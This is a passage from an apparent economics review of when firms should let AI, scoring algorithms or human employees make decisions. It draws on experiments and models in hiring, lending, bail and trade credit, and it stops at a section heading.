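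Recruiters with the better AI judged applicants less accurately than recruiters with the worse one. According to Big Think, they spent less time and effort on each résumé, followed its recommendations blindly and did not improve over time. Those with the worse AI stayed more critical and got better at working with it. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) summarises the finding that more experienced recruiters benefited from lower-quality AI but did worse than inexperienced ones when using higher-quality AI.

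The pattern for experienced recruiters fits the model, in which the firm risks losing most when the person is already good at the job. But the harm probably came about differently. In the basic model, the AI is either right or silent, and the firm suffers when it is silent. A recruiter who stops reading applications also lets through the AI's confident errors, so inattention can do more damage than the basic model allows.

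The experiment tests the claim about effort more directly than the claim about authority. All the recruiters gave their own assessments, so the experiment compares better and worse advice but doesn't show what would have happened if the AI had decided. The recruiters were also judging maths ability, which gave them no favourite candidate to push, whereas the manager in the model works partly to get his own favourite hired.

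### Credit committees that worked harder

In *The Information and Agency Effects of Scores*, Paravisini and Schoar (2012) found the opposite reaction at BancaMia, a Colombian bank that lends to very small businesses. A loan officer visits the applicant, collects information and brings the application to a committee made up of the officer, the branch manager and one or two other credit specialists. The committee can approve or reject the loan, pass the file to a more senior manager, or send the officer back for more information.

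The bank had developed a statistical score that estimated each applicant's probability of default. In eight branches, research assistants drew a random number as the committee took up each application. The number determined whether the committee worked without the score, saw it from the start, or saw it only after recording a provisional decision.

Committees that saw the score from the start spent 0.62 minutes longer on an application, 13% more than the average of 4.68 minutes without the score. They also reached a decision 3.3 percentage points more often, from a base of 89%. They spent the extra time on applications that were already slow to evaluate, and passed fewer files to senior managers. The study found no detectable change in default rates, but it could only have detected a change of more than about 2.5 percentage points.

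The committees that had to decide provisionally before seeing the score show why this happened. They had the same information as committees without the score, except that they knew it was coming. Even so, they reached a decision 3.9 points more often. The difference grew to 5.2 points after they saw the score, so about 75% of the increase came before anyone had seen it. Paravisini and Schoar attribute this to the loan officer, who knows things about the borrower that his colleagues don't. He has less reason to hide bad news or come poorly prepared if the score may soon expose him.

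The 75% is less certain than it sounds, because the two estimates behind it are not statistically distinguishable. The rise of 3.3 points is also statistically significant only by a lenient test. Still, the information in the score does not seem to have helped much. When committees changed the size of a loan after seeing the score, their revisions went in the wrong direction, as 12% of the loans they increased went into default, compared with none of those they reduced.

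### What could reconcile the two experiments

One difference is that the recruiters' AI did more of the job than the bank's score did. The AI answered the same question the recruiters had to answer, so a recruiter could accept its recommendation and move on. The bank's score estimated the risk of default but did not settle whether to lend or how much. Without the score, committees changed the requested amount in 92% of the loans they approved, and they still had this work to do once they had the score. A score like this is a poor substitute for the committee's effort, and the model predicts that effort will fall a lot only where the AI is a good substitute.

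The machines also differed in how much they revealed about people's work. In the model of Athey and colleagues, nobody can tell whether a manager who found nothing had looked at all. The score made this easier to judge, because an officer who presented a risky borrower as safe could expect his colleagues to notice. Committees that recorded a provisional decision saw the score only afterwards, so they could not rely on it for that decision, but it could still embarrass someone whose assessment it contradicted. Committee members also earned bonuses based on the number, amount and performance of the loans, so they had reasons beyond authority to process applications well.

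Neither experiment varied these features separately, so they cannot show which one matters most. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) offers some evidence on being watched. Its experiment compared workers whose reliance on an AI was visible to a human-resources evaluator with workers whose reliance was hidden. Matching the visible group's lower reliance required overruling 14% of the hidden group's accepted recommendations at random. Observation clearly changes behaviour, but a worker who wants to look independent may reject good advice without studying the case any harder, whereas the bank's score tested what the officer knew. An organisation that wants more effort should therefore monitor what people find out, and be careful about monitoring how often they agree with the AI.

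### Relying on the AI to save effort

The manager in the 2020 model privately favours one option and wants to push for it. Several models from 2026 leave out this private preference and still produce too much reliance on AI, because thinking takes effort even for someone who agrees with the organisation about the right answer.

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, describe a person who can either accept the AI's answer or solve the problem himself. Let p_AI and p_H be the probabilities that the AI and the person, respectively, would be right. Let c be the cost of his effort and s his stake, meaning his reward for a right answer plus his penalty for a wrong one. He does best by accepting the AI's answer whenever

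p_AI ≥ p_H − c/s

If he would be right 80% of the time, the AI 70%, and c/s is 0.15, he accepts the AI's answer even though he knows his own would be more likely to be right. He does so because the extra ten percentage points are not worth the work to him, not because he is confused or trusts the AI too much. A bonus of c/p_H for solving the problem correctly himself would remove the distortion.

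Holstein and colleagues tested such bonuses on 180 people recruited online, who had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted images with an AI's help. One group earned 6 pence for each correct answer. A second earned 3 pence for each correct answer, plus a 3-pence bonus if they had chosen to solve the image themselves. A third earned the same 3 pence, plus a 6-pence bonus available only when the AI's confidence was low.

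| | No bonus | Bonus on every image | Bonus when AI confidence is low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer without trying | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Accuracy where people usually beat the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Images completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

The bonuses clearly reduced reliance, but their effect on accuracy is much less certain. Holstein and colleagues report a highly significant overall gain from the targeted bonus, with a test statistic of 5.04, but put its size at only 0.09 standard deviations. With 60 people in each group, a difference that small would ordinarily give a statistic of about 0.5, far below the usual significance threshold of about 2. The targeted group also worked more slowly. Multiplying average accuracy by average images completed gives roughly 15.4 correct answers per person, compared with 16.3 for the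 group without a bonus.

Paying for independent work also encouraged people to fake it. When every image carried a bonus, participants chose to solve an image and then submitted the same answer as the AI 45.4% of the time, compared with 17.3% without a bonus. Some of these participants presumably agreed with the AI honestly, but several wrote that they had done it for the money. A firm that can't observe whether people are thinking for themselves will have trouble paying them to do so, which is the reason for using authority to motivate them.

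*Delegation and Verification Under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who also chooses how carefully to check the AI's output, and who redoes the task himself if he finds an error. He either does all the work himself, hands everything to the AI and checks it, or hands everything over unchecked. A small change in his abilities or the AI's can therefore change his behaviour completely.

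In another case using their illustrative numbers, a better AI does harm. Take a worker who succeeds at a task 75% of the time but is no good at spotting the AI's errors. He gains 8 from success, loses 6 from failure, and loses 1 through the effort of doing the task himself. The institution gains 14 from success, loses 12 from failure, and counts 30% of his loss from effort as its own. If the AI succeeds 65% of the time, he does the task himself, and the institution gets 7.2 on average. If the AI improves to 70%, he hands the task to it, because the effort he saves outweighs the slightly higher risk of failure. The institution's average payoff then falls to 6.2, and it returns to 7.2 only once the AI succeeds about 74% of the time.

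Huang and colleagues find that the AI makes workers who check well more valuable to the institution. To illustrate how to fit their model to data, they use one clinician's readings of 38 chest X-ray cases. Working alone, the clinician matched the experts on every finding in 17 cases. With the AI's output, the clinician did so in 15 and took about a third less time. The AI alone did so in 14. A difference of two cases proves nothing about clinicians in general, but it illustrates Huang and colleagues' concern that the worker saves time while the institution bears the consequences of the errors.

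Gans, who co-wrote the 2020 model, returns to the problem in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), this time with AI systems that are excellent at one task and confidently wrong at another that looks almost the same. A firm will overrate such a system if its test gives every area of work equal weight, regardless of how many of the workers' tasks fall in each. Gans compares the system's knowledge to a bridge with a safe 2-metre span and a dangerous 8-metre one. The average span is 5 metres, but someone crossing spends 80% of the walk on the longer one, so the average length of the span they are on is 6.8 metres. In the same way, workers meet the system's weak areas more often than the firm would expect from a test that counts each area once.

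In Gans's basic case, the average error workers experience is twice the tested error. A firm that adopts every system with a tolerable tested error will therefore adopt some that do more harm than good when workers rely on them blindly. Workers have a further reason to rely on such a system, because it saves them the effort of doing the task. Suppose this effort is 0.25 on a scale where a perfect AI answer is worth 1 and not using the AI is worth 0. Workers will then hand over tasks even when doing so leaves the organisation worse off by an average of up to 0.25 per task.

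Gans shows that mandatory checking helps if it reveals where the AI is unreliable and costs less than the errors it prevents. He concludes that checking is most valuable when the AI is almost good enough to trust blindly. This holds if the firm would otherwise drop a bad AI. If workers would keep using it anyway, checking is more valuable the worse the AI is. Gans also assumes that workers told to check will do so. In Huang and colleagues' model, workers decide for themselves how carefully to check, and those who are bad at checking don't check at all.

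## When a person's knowledge is worth their bias

So far, the argument for leaving a worker in charge has rested mostly on the possibility that he may not bother to study a case if someone else will decide it. Often, though, he has already studied the case before anyone asks who should decide. For example, a loan officer may have visited a shop, talked to its owner and formed an impression. He knows the same amount whether he or the AI makes the decision, so the firm only has to work out whether it can use his impression without letting his preferences affect the outcome.

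### Asking instead of handing over

That depends on whether anyone can check what he reports. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* divides most theories of direct communication into two groups. Like the 2020 model, the first group assumes that people can withhold information but cannot lie. This approach goes back to papers by Grossman and Milgrom in 1981. The second group lets people say anything they like.

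If reports are verifiable, the AI can usually get the information and keep the decision. Suppose the officer wants the loan approved and holds the shop's audited accounts. He will show them if they are excellent, so silence suggests that they are not. An officer with merely good accounts therefore does better to show his too. The same reasoning then applies to average accounts and to poor ones, until only an officer with the worst accounts has no reason to show them. The argument is weaker if the officer may not have any accounts, because then the AI can infer little from his silence.

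An impression that the owner is honest is soft information, which nobody can audit. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows how much a biased person can still communicate when nobody can check what he says. Suppose the best loan for the shop is equally likely to be any amount from nothing to $100,000. The officer knows the best amount but always wants to lend $10,000 more. For both him and the firm, the harm grows with the square of the difference between the actual loan and the amount each wants.

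If the AI took him at his word, he would add $10,000 to every figure. If it deducted $10,000 to correct for this, he would add $20,000. The AI therefore can't rely on an exact figure from him, but a vaguer statement can be credible. He can say whether the best loan is below or above $30,000, and the AI can choose the midpoint of that range, $15,000 or $65,000. When the best loan is exactly $30,000, he would like $40,000, which is $25,000 away from either midpoint, so he has no reason to prefer one. When the best loan is below $30,000 he prefers the smaller midpoint, and when it is above $30,000 he prefers the larger, so he tells the truth.

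Crawford and Sobel showed that the informed person in their model always, in effect, reveals only the interval that contains the truth. (Kono and Kandori's *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”* (2021) corrects false statements in the proof that such intervals exist, but the theorem stands.) A larger bias makes the intervals less precise. In the loan example, once the officer's bias reaches $25,000, the AI learns nothing from what he says.

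### When the biased decision is the better one

The AI could instead let the officer choose the loan. He would get the size wrong by $10,000 every time, but he would use everything he knows.

| Arrangement | Typical error in the loan (root mean square) |
|---|---|
| AI decides without asking | $28,900 |
| AI decides after asking the officer | $17,600 |
| Officer decides | $10,000 |
| Officer decides, up to a cap of $90,000 | $9,300 |

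*Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) found that a principal does better to hand over a decision than to ask for advice, as long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to her uncertainty. *Authority, Communication, and Internal Markets* (Foerster and Habermacher, 2025) describes the choice as between an unbiased but noisy decision and an informed but biased one. In the loan example, letting the officer decide is better whenever asking him would reveal anything at all, and it remains better until his bias reaches about $28,900. Above that, the AI should decide without him.

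Whether the officer should decide depends as much on the AI's uncertainty as on the officer's bias. If the AI's data had narrowed the best loan to a range of $30,000, its typical error from lending the midpoint would be about $8,700, and letting an officer with a $10,000 bias decide would increase the error. A better AI can therefore justify taking the decision away from an officer whose bias has not changed.

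The cap helps because the officer reaches $90,000 whenever the best loan is above $80,000, and the best loan in those cases averages $90,000. Foerster and Habermacher trace this kind of limit to Melumad and Shibano in 1991. With the best cap, the officer should get some discretion until the bias reaches $50,000. Setting the cap requires knowing how likely each loan size is. *Delegation without Priors* (2026) drops that assumption. Its principal knows only which situations are possible and chooses limits that minimise her worst-case regret.

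The firm sets the cap before it hears from the officer, so he cannot influence it. If the AI could instead veto his proposal afterwards, he would again have a reason to disguise what he knows. Dessein shows that keeping a veto typically leaves the principal worse off, unless the conflict of interest is extreme.

In Foerster and Habermacher's model, the informed party can also make up for some of their bias by accepting less money in return for control. Without a cap, an officer with a $40,000 bias is too biased for the firm to give him the decision for free. But if getting the loan size right is worth at least about a third as much to him, in money, as it is to the firm, he can compensate the firm for its loss and still come out ahead.

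Other results weaken the case for handing over the decision. Foerster and Habermacher cite two papers in which asking an expert can work better than delegating to him if he is himself imperfectly informed. In *Delegated Expertise, Authority, and Communication* (Deimen and Szalay, 2016), an expert who makes the decision chooses to learn only what matters to him, while one who has to persuade somebody else also learns what matters to that person. So authority may motivate an officer to investigate, as in the 2020 model, but lead him to investigate the wrong things. The firm can sometimes share control instead. *Strategic control and strategic communication* (Alonso, 2009) shows that giving an agent control over one activity can make his reports on another more informative if the two activities complement each other, but makes them less informative if the activities are substitutes.

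### Why a yes-or-no decision is different

The officer has much less room to exaggerate when the only choice is to lend or refuse than when he recommends a loan size. Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2014), in *Accept or Reject?*, study such two-option decisions, where the agent is biased towards acceptance and the principal has no private information. If the agent's bias is small, the principal always follows his recommendation, so the result is the same as letting him decide. She ignores him if his bias is large, which is better for her than letting him decide. She therefore does at least as well by keeping formal authority and asking for his advice as by letting him decide, though an agent whose advice she always follows still has real authority.

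If the AI also has a score that the officer cannot see, asking him for advice is strictly better than delegating the decision to him. His advice can distinguish between a case he would refuse, a case worth accepting if the score is good, and a case worth accepting unless the score is terrible. He cannot make use of that distinction if he has to decide without the score. Garfagnini and colleagues also show that the principal gains by committing to how she will use the advice. By promising to ignore some of her own information, she can make the agent apply a higher standard before he recommends acceptance. A human boss might find that promise hard to keep, but a firm could write it into an AI's decision rule, provided the officer trusts that nobody will change the rule later.

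### The prediction and the impression

Many lenders have an algorithm whose prediction everyone can see and an officer who knows something more. *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions* (Xu, 2024) models this arrangement. The algorithm publishes the probability that an applicant will repay rather than default. The firm either acts on that prediction or passes the case to the officer, who combines it with a private signal. The model fits equally well if an AI automatically makes the firm's choice between these two options.

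Suppose a good loan earns the firm 3, a bad one loses it 2, and refusing earns nothing. If the probability of repayment is p, lending is worth 3p − 2(1 − p) to the firm, which is positive when p is above 0.4. The loan officer gets more blame for a default than credit for a repayment, so a good loan is worth 2 to him and a bad one is worth −3. He therefore lends only when p is above 0.6. Between 0.4 and 0.6, the disagreement interval, the firm would lend and he would refuse.

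For an applicant with a prediction of 0.5, lending without consulting the officer earns the firm 0.5 on average. Suppose the officer's private signal is right 80% of the time, both for applicants who would repay and for those who wouldn't. He then puts the chance of repayment at either 0.8 or 0.2. He lends in the first case and refuses in the second, as the firm would if it had his information. He lends to half of these applicants and earns an average of 2 on each loan, so the firm gets 1.0 per applicant, twice what it gets from the prediction alone.

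An officer whose signal is right only 55% of the time puts the chance of repayment at either 0.55 or 0.45. Both are below his cut-off, so he refuses everybody and the firm gets 0. The firm would have lent in both cases. His knowledge is too weak to overcome his caution, so the firm loses the expected profit on those loans and gains nothing from what he knows.

Xu's Proposition 1 generalises the example. Giving the officer the decision is strictly better if and only if his two possible conclusions lie on opposite sides of the disagreement interval. His signal must be able to change what the firm would do, and he must then act on it as the firm would. The two conclusions must therefore be further apart than the length of the interval. The interval is 0.2 long, and the conclusions are 0.6 apart for the first officer and 0.1 apart for the second. When the prediction is 0.5, an officer is worth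 using once his signal is right more than 60% of the time.

The officer's bias does not hurt the firm here as long as it does not change his decisions. The officer who is right 80% of the time brings the firm 1.0 whether his cut-off is 0.4, 0.6 or 0.75. Bias about the size of a loan, by contrast, distorts every loan he makes. In Xu's model, more misalignment can never help the firm, but in the 2020 model an employee who dislikes the firm's choice may be worth more because he works harder to avoid that choice.

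The "only if" in Proposition 1 depends on the officer having just two possible conclusions, but real officers can reach more than two. Suppose he ends up at 0.8 in 40% of cases, at 0.2 in another 40%, and at 0.5 in the rest because he has learned nothing. He wrongly refuses the applicants at 0.5, which is inside the disagreement interval. Yet he brings the firm 0.8, more than the 0.5 from the prediction alone. A firm should therefore not take a decision away from the officer just because it sometimes disagrees with him. It has to weigh how often they disagree, and how much it loses when they do, against the cases he gets right.

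### How better information can do harm

Xu shows that a firm may be better off if a biased officer doesn't know more, in cases where both would lend on the prediction alone. In the loan example, both would do so when the prediction is above 0.6. At a prediction of 0.7, lending without the officer brings the firm 1.5.

| Officer's accuracy | His belief after a bad impression | What he then does | Firm's payoff if he decides |
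|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.66 | Lends | 1.50 |
| 70% | 0.50 | Refuses | 1.29 |
| 80% | 0.37 | Refuses | 1.56 |
| 90% | 0.21 | Refuses | 1.83 |

The least accurate officer does no harm because nothing he notices is enough to make him refuse a loan. If an officer is right 70% of the time, a bad impression lowers his estimate to 0.5, and he refuses a loan the firm would still have made. At 80% accuracy, the same impression lowers his estimate below 0.4, and the firm agrees with his refusal. With this prediction, an officer who is right between about 61% and 78% of the time is worse for the firm than one who knows almost nothing.

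The middle row also shows that the firm can lose by letting an officer decide even when his possible conclusions are further apart than the disagreement interval. This officer's are 0.84 and 0.5, a gap of 0.34.

If a firm has to let an officer decide, training him can therefore hurt the firm by giving him just enough knowledge to act on his bias. Xu proves that a firm free to keep the decision never loses from a better-informed officer, because it can always go back to lending on the prediction and earn its 1.5.

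### Requiring a person to decide

Many rules take away that freedom. Suppose the officer who is right 80% of the time assesses an applicant with a prediction of 0.8. If the firm lends without him, its average payoff is 2.0. If he has to decide, a bad impression lowers his estimate to 0.5 and he refuses, which reduces the firm's average payoff to 1.84. He improves the firm's decisions only when the prediction is between about 0.27 and 0.73. Above that range, the firm should lend without him. Below it, both the firm and the officer would refuse regardless of what he has noticed, so it makes no difference who decides.

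Xu describes a similar division of cases in child protection in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Maltreatment reports with risk scores above certain thresholds go forward automatically, and a social worker decides the others after seeing the score. The right thresholds would depend on how much the social workers know beyond the score and how their priorities differ from the agency's.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk systems. Xu reads this as requiring that a person always decide, which is a strong reading because someone can oversee a system without making each decision in it. Xu's result applies more clearly to a firm that requires an officer to sign off on every loan and treats the officer's decision as final.

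### Too much accuracy from the algorithm

Making the algorithm as accurate as possible can also leave the firm worse off, even when the firm chooses who decides. Suppose half of applicants would repay. Without an algorithm, the 80% officer decides every case and the firm gets 1.0. The firm then adds an algorithm that sorts applicants into a high and a low group and is equally accurate for those who would repay and those who would default.

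| Accuracy of the algorithm | Firm's payoff if it chooses who decides | Firm's payoff if the officer must decide |
|---|---|---|
| No algorithm | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 70% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 75% | 0.875 | 0.85 |
| 80% | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| 90% | 1.25 | 1.25 |

At 70% accuracy, the prediction never changes the officer's decisions. At 75%, applicants in the low group have a prediction of 0.25. A good impression raises the officer's belief only to 0.57, just short of his cut-off, so he refuses all of them. The firm would lend at 0.57, but it does not know which applicants made a good impression. The officer's impressions therefore no longer affect decisions on half the applicants. The algorithm is not accurate enough to replace him at 75%, but it is by 90%.

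Xu's remedy is to make the prediction less precise on one side. If the 75% algorithm also put about one in 21 of its high-group applicants into the low group, the low group's prediction would rise to about 0.27. That is just high enough for the officer to lend to an applicant who makes a good impression, and the firm's payoff would rise to 1.02.

The gain is small and the policy is strange, because the firm would be giving low scores to people whom its own algorithm had rated highly. Some of them would lose a loan as a result. The policy also works only if the officer keeps believing the scores. Xu suggests testing whether users can detect an algorithm that strategically withholds information, and whether they then stop trusting it. A firm that could bring the officer's cut-off closer to its own, for instance by blaming him less for defaults, would not need to tamper with the predictions.

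Xu suggests that conflicts of preference could explain why accurate algorithms so often fail to improve people's decisions. In one study Xu cites, clinicians choosing antidepressants were no more accurate with a machine-learning aid than without it, and less accurate than the aid alone. This result is consistent with Xu's model but is weak evidence for it, because the clinicians may have wanted the same outcomes as the aid's designers and misjudged how much weight to give its advice.

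### What the firm has to know about the officer

Every calculation here takes the officer's cut-off and accuracy as known. Xu assumes both are common knowledge, along with the firm's preferences, and that the officer combines the prediction with his signal exactly as probability theory requires. The calculations also count only what the officer knows beyond the prediction. If his good impression comes from a steady income that the algorithm has already used, he will count the same fact twice and be less useful than his record suggests.

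A firm sees an officer's decisions, but the same decisions can have different causes. An officer who refuses every applicant with a prediction of 0.5 may have a signal that is right 55% of the time and a cut-off of 0.6. Or he may have a signal that is right 80% of the time and a cut-off of 0.85. Either way, the firm gets 0 from him. In the first case, the firm should take the decision away from him. In the second, it would do better to reduce his fear of defaults, because a cut-off below 0.8 would bring it 1.0. The firm can't use repayment records to tell which case it faces, because he has made no loans to these applicants.

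Xu acknowledges that separating bias from private information is difficult, and suggests using experiments or natural variation in who decides. For example, a lender could approve a random sample of the applicants an officer wanted to refuse and see how many repay. The lender could then use such comparisons to measure the value of officers' soft information, rather than relying on how confident officers are in their impressions.

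Uncertainty about the officer's bias is a reason for caution in letting him decide. Garfagnini and colleagues cite Ottaviani's 2000 result that, in Sobel and Crawford's model, a principal who does not know how biased the agent is does better to ask the agent for advice than to delegate the decision. So far the comparison has been between the officer and an AI that shares the firm's aims, but the firm may be equally unsure about the AI's aims.

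## What happens when people may overrule the machine

An override may reflect an employee's knowledge, bias or a mistake, and a firm has to work out from the results which it was. In economists' studies of overrides, people mostly did worse than the machine in car lending, hiring and bail, but they seem to have improved decisions in trade credit and small-business lending.

### Car loans with no person involved

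The simplest test gives some cases to people and others to a machine. Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2021), in *Rise of the Machines*, analysed such a test at one of the ten largest car lenders in the United States. In 2013 the lender launched a system that approves and prices loans by itself, while its underwriters kept doing the same job. Each application had an even chance of going to the system or an underwriter. About 2 million applications from 4,000 dealerships led to about 140,000 loans.

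The underwriters' loans had a profitability of 26.4%. The machine's loans earned 2.7 percentage points more, a 10.2% improvement, and were 1.6 points less likely to default, a 6.8% improvement. Their interest rates were about 0.44 points higher. Applications were assigned at random, so the machine's better results cannot be due to easier customers. But these figures cover only the loans each side made. Higher interest rates may send some customers to other lenders, so the lender's total profit may not have risen by 10.2%.

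Part of the gap comes from a conflict of interest. Lenders bid against each other for these loans, so an underwriter who wants to win business has a reason to offer a low rate. This lender requires an exception and a higher rate when a high-risk borrower wants more than 125% of the car's value, but just below that limit the underwriter can still bid low. In that range, the underwriters' borrowers had lower credit scores, more debt relative to their income and more past bankruptcies than the machine's borrowers. After three years, the machine's loans there had a default rate 8 points lower. They were also more profitable by 7.5 points, compared with 2.3 points for the other loans in the same analysis.

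The machine therefore kept a sizeable advantage even where the cut-off gave underwriters no special reason to favour a risky borrower. The journal version of *Rise of the Machines* reports that people and the machine did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans. The underwriters' results declined as loans became riskier and more complex, while the machine's stayed fairly stable. The underwriters' wish to win business may also explain some of this decline, but even someone who cared only about the lender's profit could struggle with a complicated case.

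The experiment compared a machine working alone with people doing the whole job, so it did not test whether an underwriter could have improved the machine's decisions by overruling a few of them.

### Exceptions to a hiring test

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms that let their recruiters overrule a hiring test. The firms were filling similar low-skilled service jobs, comparable to data entry or call-centre work. Applicants answered an online questionnaire about their skills, their personality and how they would handle situations at work. An algorithm scored the answers green, yellow or red. Recruiters saw the score but could still hire the person they preferred.

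The test itself helped. The firms introduced it at different locations at different times, and workers hired with it stayed just over 25% longer than those hired without it. Longer stays are valuable in these jobs because the median worker leaves after 99 days, and the first few weeks are paid training.

Hoffman and colleagues could not observe what each recruiter knew, so they compared recruiters who often overruled the test with those who rarely did. If recruiters overrule the test only when they know better, those who do it more should get better hires. Worse hires among frequent overrulers would therefore mean that some of their choices came from bias or error.

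To measure this, Hoffman and colleagues counted every pair of applicants in which the recruiter hired the lower-scoring one and not the higher-scoring one. They divided the number of these exceptions by the maximum possible for the applicant pool. The resulting rate averaged 22%.

Recruiters who made more exceptions got worse hires. Among recruiters at the same location, those with an exception rate one standard deviation higher hired people whose job tenures were 6% to 7% shorter. The test also helped less where exceptions were more frequent. It increased tenure by just over 25% at locations with an average exception rate, but by about 9% at locations one standard deviation above the average.

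Hoffman and colleagues found no evidence that exceptions raised output per hour at the six firms that supplied data on it. This gives no support to the idea that recruiters were accepting shorter tenure to get more productive workers.

Firms sometimes hired applicants a month or more after a recruiter had passed them over. Yellow applicants who had lost out to a red one stayed about 12% longer than the red workers hired ahead of them, and green applicants stayed about 14% longer. Green applicants who had lost out to a yellow one stayed only about 4% longer, a difference that could be due to chance. The clearest harm therefore came from ignoring the test's worst score, red, while choosing a yellow applicant over a green one may have done little harm.

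The data do not include job offers, so a recruiter who hired a yellow applicant after every green one had declined an offer would look as if she had overruled the test. Hoffman and colleagues found the same result in pools with at least as many green applicants as hires, where this mistake is less likely. The recruiters also decided for themselves how often to make exceptions, and no firm imposed a strict rule, so nobody knows how well the average recruiter would have done under one.

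Hoffman and colleagues model a recruiter's preferences and mistakes as a single term, because both have the same effect on whom she hires. A firm seeking a remedy would need to separate them. Pay tied to results might restrain a recruiter who favours people like herself, but it would not help an overconfident one see where her interviews mislead her. The recruiters in the study generally did not supervise the people they hired, so they had little chance to learn this on the job.

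### Judges and the outcomes nobody sees

A judge who keeps somebody in jail until trial cannot see what that person would have done if released, just as a lender cannot see whether a refused applicant would have repaid. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) estimates this using 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city between 2016 and 2020.

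The law directs these judges to release most defendants while keeping misconduct low, where misconduct is a missed court date or a new arrest before the case ends. An algorithm adds up points for facts such as age and prior convictions, scores the risk of each from 1 to 6, and recommends release or detention. *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain.

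An override is not necessarily a mistake. A judge who thinks the algorithm detains too many people will release more of them and see more misconduct, even if she agrees with the algorithm about who is riskiest. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's release rate. For a judge who released 83% of defendants, they asked how much misconduct would have followed if the algorithm had released the 83% with the lowest risk scores.

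Some of those people were in jail because the judge had detained them. To estimate what they would have done, Angelova and colleagues relied on the court's rota, which assigns judges to cases more or less at random within a given shift. Different judges therefore see similar defendants, and the estimate can proceed in four steps (the percentages here are invented):

1. Take only the defendants whom the algorithm would release at the chosen rate.
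2. For each judge, find the share of this group that she released and the misconduct rate among those she released. Suppose judges who released 80% of the group saw a misconduct rate of 13%, and judges who released 90% saw a rate of 14%.
3. Extend this line to a judge who releases the whole group. The line reaches 15%, which is the estimate for the algorithm.
4. Compare the estimate with the judge's own result. If 18% of all the defendants she released committed misconduct, she did 3 points worse than the algorithm.

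The method depends on the line continuing as expected beyond the judges in the data. The extension is usually short, because many judges release nearly all the low-scoring defendants. Angelova and colleagues also got similar results when they drew the line in other ways. Without the random assignment, they could only have assumed the best or the worst about everyone in jail, and the share of judges who do worse than the algorithm could have been anything from 0% to 98%.

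Angelova and colleagues find that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10% did better in both accuracy and fairness. Nearly 70% would have done at least as well by tossing a coin to decide which recommendations to override. On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%, without increasing the number of people released.

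General caution cannot explain this result, because the comparison holds the release rate fixed. A judge who was harsher towards one group for illegal reasons would also do badly, even if she predicted misconduct well. But Angelova and colleagues found similar results within groups defined by race, age, education and seriousness of the charge, and concluded that most of these judges were simply worse than the algorithm at predicting misconduct.

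The better and worse judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, and for similar defendants, so counting overrides would not have distinguished them. They differed in how they used information that the algorithm ignored. Angelova and colleagues built a second algorithm to imitate the judges' decisions using only the facts that the original algorithm used. The better judges outperformed this imitation, which suggests that the other information they considered was useful. The worse judges underperformed it, so what they added was mostly noise.

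In a survey, the worse judges said they gave more weight to demographic factors such as race, while the better judges said they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and ability to pay. After the worse judges heard a case about somebody arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, their release rate for unrelated defendants fell by as much as 12 points, according to an NBER chart. The better judges showed no such drop. The two groups had similar politics and experience, but the better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

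A machine could use much of what the better judges knew. Judges in this city generally decided before the hearing, from a written report and without speaking to the defendant. Alongside the scores, the report gave the details of the charges, the defendant's address and any warnings about mental illness or danger to others. A newer algorithm might use some of this information and reduce the better judges' advantage.

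The estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to show reliably which of them belong to the 10%. This makes it hard for a court to let only its skilled judges override the machine.

### Suppliers with more room to disagree

A supplier who lets business customers pay later usually knows more about them than a bail judge knows about a defendant. He takes their orders, talks to them and may visit their premises. In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) tested whether this knowledge improves on a machine's credit limits. They worked with Credit2B, a company that uses a neural network to predict whether a customer will pay on time, then recommends how much credit the supplier should allow based on that prediction.

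At the end of November 2018, Credit2B gave a random half of 428 suppliers an on-screen slider that let them raise or lower the recommended limit. It told them to use the slider to add their "expertise and private information". Suppliers in both halves could already depart from the recommendation within their employers' rules, so the experiment compared more discretion with less. Departures from the recommended limit grew by 18% more among suppliers with the slider.

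These suppliers did not lend more in total. They made many small cuts and fewer large increases, and moved credit towards customers the machine rated as riskier. Even so, late payments to them fell by 13% more than late payments to the other suppliers over the next two months. Debts owed to them were also less likely to end up with a collection agency.

The improvement came from private customers that had no account on Facebook, Twitter or LinkedIn. Suppliers with the slider did no better than those without it on listed companies or on private ones with such an account. Costello and colleagues suggest that the machine's assessments of these customers already reflected much of what a supplier could add. Small private firms are the classic example of borrowers a lender benefits from knowing personally, so human knowledge played a narrower role here than one might have expected.

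Where customers had many other suppliers to choose from, the extra discretion made late payment worse. This may reflect a sensible commercial choice rather than human bias. Orders rose by 68% more at suppliers with the slider, and a firm may reasonably accept some late payments to win a customer. The machine predicted only whether customers would pay on time. An employee who overruled it to win profitable sales would be better aligned with the firm than the machine, even though his record on late payment would be worse.

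The evidence on sales is weaker than the evidence on payments. The order figures are totals for each supplier and come mainly from customers' own reports and projections, so they cannot show that the riskier credit brought in the extra business. Costello and colleagues also could not see how firms rewarded their employees, who may have wanted the sales for their own reasons. The system kept no record of how suppliers moved the slider, and two months is a short time to judge a loan portfolio. Costello also served on Credit2B's advisory board.

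### A lender that brought people back

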